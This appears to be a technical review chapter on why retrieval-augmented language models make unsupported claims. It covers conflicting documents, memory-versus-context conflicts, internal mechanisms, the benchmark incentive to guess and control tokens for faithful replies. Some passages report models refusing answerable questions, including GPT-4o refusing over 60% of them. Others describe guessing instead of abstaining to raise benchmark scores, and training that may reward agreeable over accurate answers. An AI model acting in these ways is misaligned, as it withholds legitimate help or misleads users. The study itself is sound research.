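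Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with a single passage, at 73.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest with several documents, at 47.4%. These scores understate how often the models refused, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure, and models often gave "missing information" as the reason when the flaw was something else. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 more tokens improved its refusal score by less than one point.

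In other conflicts, the documents contain clues to the right answer. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation, DRQA, with 568 questions about invented company facts, such as how far a grocery chain cut its food waste in the second quarter of 2024. Models can't know the answers from training, and all three tested scored 0% without documents.

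Each question comes with five or ten documents. One is correct, while others are outdated, contain a plausible falsehood or don't answer the question at all. The outdated documents sound authoritative, and only their dates show that they are old. The false ones contain mild hedges, such as "preliminary findings" in a report or "last I heard" in a chat.

### Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding

Li and colleagues propose a method for such conflicts that needs no training. It compares the model's predictions for each document separately and uses two confidence scores to determine which document should influence the answer most.

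The first is document-level confidence, q. Before the model answers, the program shows it one document at a time and asks whether that document contains enough information to answer the question. The program calculates q from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as Mulakkayala and colleagues do for their support score, but q rates a document rather than a claim in an answer.

The second is token-level confidence, c, which the program recalculates for every document at each step of the answer. It uses the ten largest logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For each logit z, it sets α = ln(1 + eᶻ) + 1. With S as the sum of the ten α values and ψ as the digamma function (the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function),

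c = 1 − (1 ÷ ln 10) × Σ (α/S) × [ψ(S + 1) − ψ(α + 1)]

The sum is an expected entropy, which is high when the ten tokens have similar scores. A high c therefore means that the document points clearly to one next token.

The program adds q and c for each document. It favours the document with the highest total and suppresses the one with the lowest:

new logits = logits with all documents + ε × (logits with favoured document − logits with suppressed document)

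Here ε is the difference between the two totals. Suppose a correct document gives the reduction as 8%, a false one gives 15% and a third is irrelevant. Their q values are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.10, and c is 0.02 for each, so ε is 0.80. With all three documents, the logits are 20.0 for "8" and 20.5 for "15", so ordinary decoding would choose 15%, which is wrong. The correct document alone gives logits of 24 for "8" and 19 for "15", while the irrelevant one gives 18 for both. The new logits are 24.8 for "8" and 21.3 for "15", so the answer becomes 8%.

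The false document would have won if its q had been 0.95. Neither score measures truth, and the model rates each document alone, so it can't compare the documents' dates at that stage. The low c values in the example are realistic for large logits. If one logit is 30 and the other nine are 15, the next token is practically certain, but c is only 0.02. A ten-way tie at 15 gives a c of 0.01. In such cases q almost entirely determines which document wins.

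The table shows accuracy on DRQA in percent.

| | Five documents: ordinary / new method | Ten documents: ordinary / new method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4 / 16.7 | 7.4 / 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8 / 21.5 | 10.6 / 13.0 |
| Phi-3-medium | 15.0 / 20.3 | 10.9 / 12.3 |

The method gained 1.4 to 5.3 points, but the models still failed on more than three-quarters of the questions. On four benchmarks without deliberate conflicts, it gained at most 1.7 points. It is also slow, because the model must process every document separately as well as all of them together. With ten documents, the smallest model took 38 minutes instead of 8 to complete DRQA.

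Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With the smallest model and five documents, dropping token-level confidence made almost no difference (+0.2 points). Dropping document-level confidence lowered the score by 6.3 points, to below that of ordinary decoding. Choosing the favoured and suppressed documents at random gave 12.9%, which was 1.4 points above ordinary decoding. About a quarter of the full gain therefore did not depend on choosing the right document.

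Part of that gain may come from the new method choosing an answer more often, since DRQA marks refusals as wrong, along with answers that only report a discrepancy. In one example, ordinary decoding reported that the documents disagreed about the date of an incident, while the new method gave the expected answer. Li and colleagues do not report how often each method did not choose an answer.

### What a better retriever would fix

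Better retrieval can supply missing facts if the collection contains them. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that checks whether it has retrieved enough information to answer and searches again if something is missing. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches for "rashes" or "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly on FramesQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts. It also plans and rewrites its searches, so the sufficiency check may account for only part of that result.

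Retrieval can reduce the problem of outdated passages too. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds keywords to its searches to limit results to recent sources.

An agent can find more of the evidence and still give almost as many wrong answers. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) made an agent keep a list of the sub-questions it still had to answer, without changing the retriever. For "Who married the publisher of *The North Star*?", the list should stop the agent from looking up the marriage of someone who only wrote for the newspaper. On 1,000 MuSiQue questions, wrong answers with a required passage missing fell from 383 to 274, but total wrong answers fell only from 577 to 572. The agent abstained more often and made more mistakes after finding the evidence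 or deciding too early that it had enough. Some of the apparent increase in premature decisions arose because the list made them easier to detect. The list helped more with a different retriever, raising accuracy from 44.9% to 50.2%.

A better retriever can make the remaining irrelevant passages more harmful. Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages near the top of the search results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the irrelevant passages in the top five even more distracting. A passage that looks enough like an answer to be ranked highly by both the retriever and the reranker is also more likely to mislead the model that writes the answer.

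Ranking by relevance does not remove false passages either, because a false passage can still be about exactly the right subject. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer. When the prompt gave priority to the documents, GPT-5.6 adopted the wrong answer on about 20% of the trivia questions from TriviaQA that it had answered correctly without passages. When the prompt allowed it to rely on its own knowledge, the figure was about 8%.

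## Why answers go beyond the evidence: the model's memory and training

A model can also make unsupported claims when the retrieved passages are correct and sufficient. The passage about George Harrison gives both dates needed to work out that he was 25 when his first solo album came out. A model may still answer 27 if it learned in training to treat "All Things Must Pass" as that album. It can use facts stored in its weights, often called parametric knowledge, instead of the information in the passages. Training can also teach a model to add details of its own, or to guess when it should abstain.

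### When memory and the passages disagree

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. The models answered each question once from memory and again with a document in the prompt. Some documents gave the correct answer, but in others Wu and colleagues had altered it, for example by multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

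The maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg. When asked for this dose, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 30 mg when given the correct document. With the document altered to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but with the dose changed to 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

The table shows how often (in %) each model gave its remembered answer, the document's answer or neither. It covers cases where only one of those two answers was right.

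| | Only memory correct: memory / document / neither | Only document correct: memory / document / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 / 31.3 / 10.2 | 4.2 / 90.1 / 5.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 / 49.0 / 12.2 | 7.4 / 86.0 / 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 / 60.8 / 6.5 | 4.1 / 90.3 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 / 52.9 / 26.3 | 4.1 / 79.3 / 16.6 |

Keeping a wrong remembered answer was therefore a fairly small problem in this test. When the document was right, each of the six models kept its own wrong answer only 4% to 7% of the time, and five of them more often gave an answer that matched neither the document nor the model's memory. The models followed false documents much more often, but those answers, though wrong, are supported by the document.

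The models followed the document less often when their answer from memory had a high token probability. A rise of 10 percentage points in that probability lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Wu and colleagues used this to build a simple correction, which converts the token probabilities of the answer from memory and the answer from the document to percentiles and gives the answer that ranks higher.

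On an equal mix of the two kinds of case, the correction raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. GPT-4o then followed false documents about 21% of the time, down from 61%, but relied on its memory instead of correct documents about 17% of the time, up from 4%. This makes it less suitable for a system whose answers must come from its documents.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports a similar test on newer models. The test used 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, each with a single sentence asserting a wrong answer. The table shows how often (in %) each model adopted the wrong answer in three situations.

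| | Sentence supplied with the question | Sentence supplied after the model had answered | Model told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

(The last column covers 100 of the questions and leaves out responses that gave neither answer. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted its answer essentially every time.)

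The middle column resembles the situation where a chat assistant answers from memory and then runs a search. In that situation, Claude switched to the new answer for 95% of the questions about obscure subjects but only 72% of those about well-known ones, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

A one-sentence document is not much like a retrieved passage, though. GPT-5.6 adopted false answers much less often from the longer altered passages that Zhou and colleagues used, but they tested it only on questions that it had answered correctly without passages.

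How much a model relies on memory also depends on details of the prompt that should not matter. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, told 31 open models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked them about it. Rewording the question changed the share of answers that came from memory by up to 95 percentage points in the same model. Larger models answered from memory more often, partly because some of the smaller ones had never learned the facts.

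Inserting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells before the question raised one Pythia model's use of the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same kind of paragraph lowered it by up to 39 percentage points in models from other families. A coherent passage that elaborated on the false statement made all 31 models more likely to adopt it. A result from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat passages in general.

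Facts that change over time may be a particular problem. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist new information most consistently when a fact is changeable or disputed, and that this predicts resistance better than the fact's popularity. If that holds generally, models are most likely to resist passages about the facts that operators most need retrieval to update. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect after accounting for popularity, using how often editors had revised a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, as the predictor. But the questions in that study were mostly about facts that don't change, such as who directed a film.

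### Copying from the passages and adding stored knowledge

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) looked for the two influences inside Llama models. These models represent each token as a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. In every layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, including those in the passages. A feed-forward layer then adds a result computed from that token's vector alone. Earlier research suggests that feed-forward layers store much of what a model learned in training. The last layer's output vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

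Some attention heads, which Sun and colleagues call copying heads, tend to make the tokens they attend to more probable in the output. Sun and colleagues propose that unsupported claims arise when information from these heads gets lost while the later feed-forward layers add too much stored knowledge. They measure the two effects with separate scores.

The external context score estimates how much use the model makes of the passages. For each head and each answer token, the program selects the 10% of passage tokens that receive the most attention and averages their final vectors. With e as that average and x as the final vector of the answer token,

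external context score = (e · x) ÷ (|e| |x|)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is close to 1 when the answer token resembles the passage tokens that the head attended to.

The parametric knowledge score estimates how much a feed-forward layer contributes. The program converts the vector into token probabilities just before the layer (p) and just after it (q), using a technique called the logit lens. With m as the average of p and q,

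parametric knowledge score = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

The score is zero if the layer leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a layer lowers the probability of "25", the answer that the passage supports, from 0.7 to 0.3 and raises that of "27" from 0.3 to 0.7, the score is 0.08. The opposite change would also give a score of 0.08. The score therefore measures how much a layer changes the prediction, and attributing that change to memory requires assuming that feed-forward layers mainly supply stored facts.

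Sun and colleagues computed both scores for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on *RAGTruth*, the collection in which people marked unsupported words. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the average external context score was higher for responses without unsupported content. In the later feed-forward layers, parametric knowledge scores were higher for responses that contained unsupported content.

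They also used GPT-4o to judge whether the heads had attended to the relevant part of the passage when the model made an unsupported claim. By its judgment, they had in 77.5% of cases. So the model usually found the right text but failed to carry the information into its answer.

To test whether these components cause the errors, Sun and colleagues replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of well-supported responses, and did so significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers. This is good evidence that the components matter for producing supported text, but weaker evidence that they cause unsupported claims, because damage to any important component would make good responses less probable.

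A second intervention, AARF, is more informative because it is designed to reduce errors. It combines the two scores into a risk score for each token. When the risk is above a threshold, it strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful overall than the ordinary ones, though Sun and colleagues claim only that the method reduces unsupported content "to a certain extent".

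The combined score also detects unsupported responses. On *RAGTruth*, its best version for each of three Llama models reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, about 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method.

Later studies support parts of this explanation. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to models from several families and found that the remembered answer and the answer in the prompt separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. This fits *ReDeEP*'s emphasis on later layers. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), Geissler, Carella and colleagues trained a classifier on how much attention each head of a Llama 3 model gave to the passages compared with the answer generated so far. It detected up to 77% of the answers that GPT-3.5 had labelled inconsistent. The amount of attention is therefore useful for detecting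 inconsistent answers, even if heads often attend to the right text before an error.

CORTEX, the detector by Furumai and colleagues, uses a related idea. It runs an open model on a finished answer twice, once with the passages and once without, and subtracts one set of internal vectors from the other. The difference should be larger or more coherent for tokens that the passages support. CORTEX also accounts for passages that influence a token indirectly, through earlier parts of the answer. For example, once an answer has stated Harrison's birth date, his age can follow from that text with little further attention to the passage.

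CORTEX identified unsupported tokens better than five other methods on two benchmarks. This result shows that unsupported tokens depend less on the passages than supported ones do. The model that reads the answer is usually not the one that wrote it, so the result doesn't show which component of the original model failed.

Other findings make it doubtful that particular heads have fixed roles. Fouilhé and colleagues cite earlier research in which heads that favoured the prompt and heads that favoured memory could switch roles when the conflict changed slightly. The effect of changing several heads together also differed from the sum of their separate effects. *Understanding the Interplay* adds that methods for tracing a prediction to its source can give contradictory results when they examine only some of a model's parameters. Changing the heads that Sun and colleagues identified in Llama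 models may therefore not reliably fix errors in other models or with other prompts.

### Training on answers that go beyond their source

Training data can teach a model to add unsupported claims even if the model's components work as intended. During training, the model receives a passage and a conversation or question, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make an example response more probable. Suppose the passage describes a film and the example response adds "my brother saw it twice". The passage gives no basis for those words, so training can make them more probable only by teaching the model to add such remarks.

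In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) had people examine the standard datasets for conversation based on supplied knowledge, including Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one speaker could consult Wikipedia. More than 60% of the responses contained unsupported content. Models trained on the data produced such responses at an even higher rate.

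One possible reason for the amplification is how programs choose tokens. If 60% of training responses to similar passages add a personal remark, a model that learned the data perfectly would give such remarks a total probability of 0.6. A program that always picks the more probable option would then add a remark every time. Real text has many possible continuations, so the effect would be less extreme.

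These datasets were designed to sound like people chatting, and people add opinions and anecdotes that are not in any source. The responses may have been quite good training data for a conversational partner, but they become a problem when the same model is supposed to answer only from its passages. Current models learn from very different data, so the 60% figure should not be applied to them, but a model can learn to add unsupported material from any training answers that contain more than their sources do.

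### Why scoring can reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace false answers to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They compare this with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones and prove that, roughly,

rate of false statements ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

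The full result subtracts two terms that are small when there are many more possible errors than valid statements and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. Sorting errors are unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give false answers to at least about 20% of questions about birthdays. Retrieval can supply a missing birthday, but if the search doesn't find it, the model's memory is still unreliable.

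Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers optimize models for tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one abstains on the other 40, it scores 60, while a model that guesses and gets 10 of them right scores 70 despite giving 30 wrong answers.

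Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, while the tenth can give partial credit. They add that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still has a better expected score than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful. DRQA, the benchmark of conflicting company documents, for example, marks refusals as wrong.

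A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points, the rule for effective reliability applies, with k in place of c. Answering is worthwhile only if the probability p of being correct is high enough:

p > k ÷ (1 + k)

Ordinary scoring has k = 0, so any chance of being right makes an answer worthwhile.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold t in the instructions of existing benchmarks and setting the penalty to t ÷ (1 − t). Substituting this for k in the rule gives p > t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, although their text gives 2, which doesn't match their formula. A model could then adapt to each threshold without having to infer how cautious the test's designers wanted it to be.

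A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −k, then adding k to every score and dividing by 1 + k changes the scores to 1, k ÷ (1 + k) and 0. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer.

### Objections to the incentive argument

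The rule concerns whether an answer is correct, not whether the passages support it. Suppose the passages lack the answer, but the model remembers one that has a 90% chance of being right. At a 75% threshold, the model should give that answer even though it is unsupported. Scoring answers this way would discourage bad guesses but not correct additions from memory. A system that must stay within its documents also needs a penalty for unsupported claims, even when they are true.

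The rule also assumes that a model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But Karmakar and Chatterjee found that small models' stated confidence was far above their accuracy on a hard benchmark. A model that puts its chance at 95% when the true figure is 50% would still answer at a threshold of 90%, where each error loses 9 points.

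Even with perfect calibration, the argument shows which behaviour earns the best score without establishing that the score caused it. A developer can reward abstention during training and accept lower scores on some benchmarks. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes two other explanations. One is that people who rate answers prefer responses that agree with them, so training on their ratings may reward agreeable answers over accurate ones. The other is a proof that no language model can match the truth on all possible inputs.

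Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so the proof does not make false claims inevitable. The practical limit is on how many questions a model can answer without error. The preference for agreeable answers is a more serious rival explanation, and it could operate alongside the incentive from benchmarks.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" don't distinguish trivial mistakes from dangerous ones. The categories also don't account for long answers that contain several errors, or for models that express doubt by hedging, leaving out a detail or asking a question.

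### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures both what models know and whether they abstain when they don't know something. It penalizes wrong answers in its net score and separately reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20, its rate is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. The rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. The share of its given answers that are wrong is lower, at 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

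In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that, at maximum effort, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 50%. The rates for two Google models were much lower, at 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

All these companies compete on many of the same benchmarks, so the common incentive to guess can't fully explain the differences, and choices in training must matter too. Artificial Analysis (2026) also found a large change within one company. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51%, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and accuracy did not fall. Abstaining should lower a model's accuracy if some of its guesses would have been right. The newer model may have stored enough additional facts to make up for the loss, or it may be that few of the guesses it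 gave up would have been right.

A low rate is not enough to make a model useful. As with truthfulness scores, a model can do well on this measure by answering hardly any questions. On a results page from around September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The highest accuracy was 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

Some rankings now reward abstention. Raschka reports in *AA Intelligence Index* that version 5.0 of the firm's overall index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to how often a model avoids a wrong answer on the questions it fails to answer correctly. If the index adds these weighted rates, the model in the example above would gain from answering one more question only if its chance of being right were above about 77%. Not every ranking therefore creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe,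 though this index gives most of its weight to other tests.

AA-Omniscience gives models no passages, so its results can't be used as error rates for retrieval systems. They are most relevant when a search returns nothing useful and the model must either answer from memory or abstain. When a search returns something that looks relevant, the same model may abstain much less, as Gemini did in the tests by Joren and colleagues.

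## Control tokens in the input that ask for a supported answer

With control tokens, a developer can keep every training example and label each one by how well the evidence supports its answer. Deleting the examples whose answers go beyond their evidence might leave little to train on.

The method has four steps:

1. A program scores every training answer for support. The score can come from word overlap with the evidence, an entailment model or an answer ranker, which scores how well a sentence answers the question.
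2. The program sorts the scores into a few ranges and assigns a token to each range.
3. It puts the token in front of the question and evidence, and training makes the example answer more probable given all three. The model thus learns P(answer | question, evidence, token).
4. In use there is no finished answer to score, so the operator always supplies the token for the best range.

For the George Harrison passage, one training answer might be "He was 25", labelled "supported", and another might be "He was 25, and my dad still has the record", labelled "unsupported". Because of its label, the second example mostly teaches the model what to write after the token "unsupported", but the model can still learn from it how to work out an age from two dates.

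### From labels for style to labels for support

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) popularized such tokens as "control codes" in *CTRL*. They trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text and started each sequence with a code for its origin, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a stabbing scene after the code for horror stories and a favorable review of a kitchen tool after the code for reviews. The codes took little work to assign because the developers already knew where each text came from. They mark style, topic or task, and do not indicate whether a text is supported.

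Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, used the same device for support. The task was to write the opening sentence of a biography from a table of facts about the person. The training sentences came from Wikipedia, and 62% of them contained information that was not in the table. Filippova tried two ways of scoring them. The first counts words:

unsupported share = 1 − (words that also appear in the table ÷ all words in the sentence)

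This score penalizes harmless inferences. For example, one sentence described a man as a footballer and manager. This was obvious from the clubs in his table, but the sentence scored badly because the table had no entry for occupation.

The second score compares two models trained on the same sentences, but only one model also receives the table as input. Suppose the table lists a profession, writer, but no nationality. After "is a", the model with the table gives a high probability to "writer", while the other model spreads its probability over many words, including "French". If the real sentence continues with "French", the model without the table predicted it better, which suggests that the word has no basis in the table. The score is the share of words that the model without the table predicts better and the model with the table fails to predict.

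Filippova sorted the scores into five ranges and used the token for the lowest range when generating text. People then rated the output for 200 tables.

| | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table facts per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No token | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Token from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Token from two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

With the second kind of token, the sentences became more faithful without stating fewer facts.

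### Why a label can change the answer

Bayes' rule explains how the label works. For a given question and its evidence,

P(answer | label) = P(answer) × P(label | answer) ÷ P(label)

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) traces this use of the rule to Plug and Play Language Models, an earlier method for steering text. P(label) is the same for every possible answer, so it only rescales the result. An answer's probability given the label is therefore proportional to its probability without the label, multiplied by how often answers like it receive the label.

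Suppose a model gives the supported answer with probability 0.4 and an unsupported one with probability 0.6. The scorer labels 90% of supported answers "supported", but also 10% of unsupported ones. The probability that an answer is supported and gets this label is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the probability that it is unsupported and gets the label is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Conditioning on the label therefore raises the probability of the supported answer from 0.4 to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

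| Supported answer before | Label given to supported / unsupported answers | Supported answer after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% / 10% | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 60% / 40% | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 90% / 10% | 0.16 |

A poor scorer makes the label nearly useless, as the second row shows. In the third row the scorer is good, but the model assigns little probability to the supported answer without the label, and with it would still give an unsupported answer 84% of the time. This could happen when the model has strongly memorized a wrong answer or can't do the reasoning that connects the evidence to the right one.

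The calculation also assumes that a supported answer exists. If the operator always supplies the token "supported", the model receives it even when the retriever has found nothing useful. A model that hasn't also been trained to abstain can then only give an unsupported answer or a supported sentence that doesn't answer the question.

### Three tokens for Wizard of Wikipedia

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, applied control tokens to conversations based on a supplied text. (This is a different study from the one that proposed the "According to the passage" test.) They used the Wizard of Wikipedia dataset, in which one speaker, the "wizard", has access to Wikipedia and marks the passage used for each reply.

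Many of the replies have little to do with the marked passage. In one conversation, the passage describes the San Antonio Spurs only as a basketball team from San Antonio, but the wizard reminisces about watching them from box seats that belonged to a girlfriend's father. Of the 73,571 training replies, 44% use the first person, and an entailment model classified only 23% of all the replies as entailed by the passage.

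Rashkin and colleagues gave each training reply three tokens.

| Property | How the program measures it | Possible values | Value in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective voice | A word list finds first-person singular pronouns | First person, no first person | No first person |
| Lexical precision | Share of the reply's words that appear in the evidence | Low, medium, high (a third of replies each) | High |
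| Entailment | An entailment model compares the reply with the evidence | Entailed, not entailed | Entailed |

The measures have different weaknesses. For instance, a reply that repeats the evidence but drops the word "not" still has high lexical precision, although it means the opposite. The entailment token is meant to cover such cases.

They then trained two language models, GPT-2 and T5, with and without the tokens. The next table shows how each token affected T5's results, in percent, on conversations set aside for development.

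| Tokens | Replies without first person | Words found in evidence | Replies judged entailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 63.9 | 44.4 |
| Objective voice | 99.4 | 70.7 | 65.1 |
| Lexical precision | 63.3 | 76.1 | 60.7 |
| Entailment | 80.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| All three | 99.9 | 84.2 | 89.4 |

The control token for avoiding the first person raised entailment by more than 20 points on its own, so much of the unsupported content must have been personal remarks. These are less of a problem in ordinary question answering.

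On the test set, using all three tokens together raised the share of entailed replies from 45.1% to 89.0%. The same entailment model labeled the training replies and scored the test replies, so a model that had learned the entailment token perfectly would have reached 100%. T5 fell 11 points short because it did not fully learn or follow the tokens.

The human ratings are more informative because the other measurement is circular. Three people rated each of 100 replies per system from 1 to 5. With the tokens, average faithfulness rose from 3.66 to 4.64 and objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66.

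### Resampling and filtered training data

Rashkin and colleagues also tested resampling, which needs no retraining. The program generates a reply, checks it for all three properties and tries again if it fails, up to ten times. With unlimited attempts, the replies would follow exactly the distribution given by Bayes' rule, with "passes all checks" as the label. But if each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, ten attempts produce an acceptable reply only 65% of the time.

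In an appendix, they tried an even simpler method without control tokens. They discarded every training reply that failed any of the checks and trained T5 on the remaining 12,000 or so.

| T5 version | Judged entailed | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| Control tokens | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| Resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
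| Tokens and resampling | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |
| Trained on faithful replies only | 91.9% | not rated | not rated | not rated |

Resampling alone left 25.3% of replies not entailed, so the program failed in all ten attempts for at least that share. Adding resampling to the control tokens raised the automatic score from 89.0% to 94.0%, but people rated the replies as significantly less faithful (in the statistical sense). One possible reason is that selecting replies with an imperfect entailment model also selects those the model wrongly classifies as entailed.

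Training on the faithful replies alone (last row) gave a higher entailment score than the tokens did. Rashkin and colleagues write that the controlled model may be up to 2% better on this measure, but that is true only of the version that also resamples. They point out that a model with tokens can still produce other styles on request, while a model trained only on the faithful replies can't. This is not much of an advantage for an operator who only wants supported answers.

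Filippova had found the opposite. Training on the cleanest 20% of the biographies gave precise sentences that left out many facts, and the result was too poor to show to human raters. The findings may differ because Filippova trained a small network from scratch, which needed many examples to learn to write, while T5 had already learned to write from other text. If so, the main reason for keeping bad examples is weaker for any model with extensive pretraining.

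### Supported replies that don't respond

The drop in relevance was more serious than the small change in ratings implies. In one conversation, the user asks when a chemist made Chanel's perfume No. 5. The ordinary T5 replied "he was making it in the 1920s". The version with tokens and resampling gave a fully supported reply that hardly answered the question. It repeated the whole evidence sentence, which explains that Chanel wanted a scent for the liberated spirit of that decade.

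Dziri and colleagues, who found that most replies in such datasets contain unsupported content, also tested the tokens with GPT-2. Two linguists judged 200 replies per model and dataset. They classed a reply as "uncooperative" if the evidence supported it but it did not fit the conversation. The table shows percentages without and with the tokens. (The remaining replies were too vague to contain any facts.)

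| | Wholly or partly unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 81.2 → 36.0 | 11.7 → 19.5 | 3.6 → 42.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 81.5 → 67.0 | 5.5 → 13.5 | 5.5 → 17.0 |
| TopicalChat | 79.0 → 65.2 | 6.5 → 12.1 | 5.0 → 20.7 |

On Wizard of Wikipedia, the tokens cut unsupported replies by 45 points but raised useful supported replies by only 8. A rise in uncooperative replies offset most of the drop, and most of these replies copied large parts or all of the evidence.

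The reduction was also much smaller on the other two datasets, where the evidence averages 215 and 300 words, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia. The datasets differ in other ways too, but a retrieval system that supplies five 100-word passages is closer in evidence length to these two.

Bayes' rule explains the copying. Suppose that, without a label, 30% of a model's replies are supported and responsive, 10% merely copy the evidence, and 60% are unsupported. Copied text has high word overlap with the evidence, so the label "high precision" might go to 95% of the copies, 50% of the responsive replies and 10% of the unsupported ones. Conditioning on that label lowers the share of unsupported replies to 20% and raises that of responsive ones to 49%, but it also triples the share of copies to 31%. None of the three tokens measures whether a reply fits the question, and in the data of Rashkin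 and colleagues the automatic scores had almost no correlation with human ratings of relevance.

Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, measured the copying directly. They retested the tokens for lexical precision and entailment with BART, another language model, on five datasets. Scores on an automatic measure of factual consistency rose on all five, for instance from 0.86 to 0.92 on the Wizard of Wikipedia topics that also appeared in training. On Personachat, where the evidence is a short description of the speaker, the score rose from 0.35 to 0.63. The longest sequence of words that a reply shared with this description, in the same order but not necessarily adjacent, grew from 33% of the reply to 66%, compared with 25% in replies written by people.

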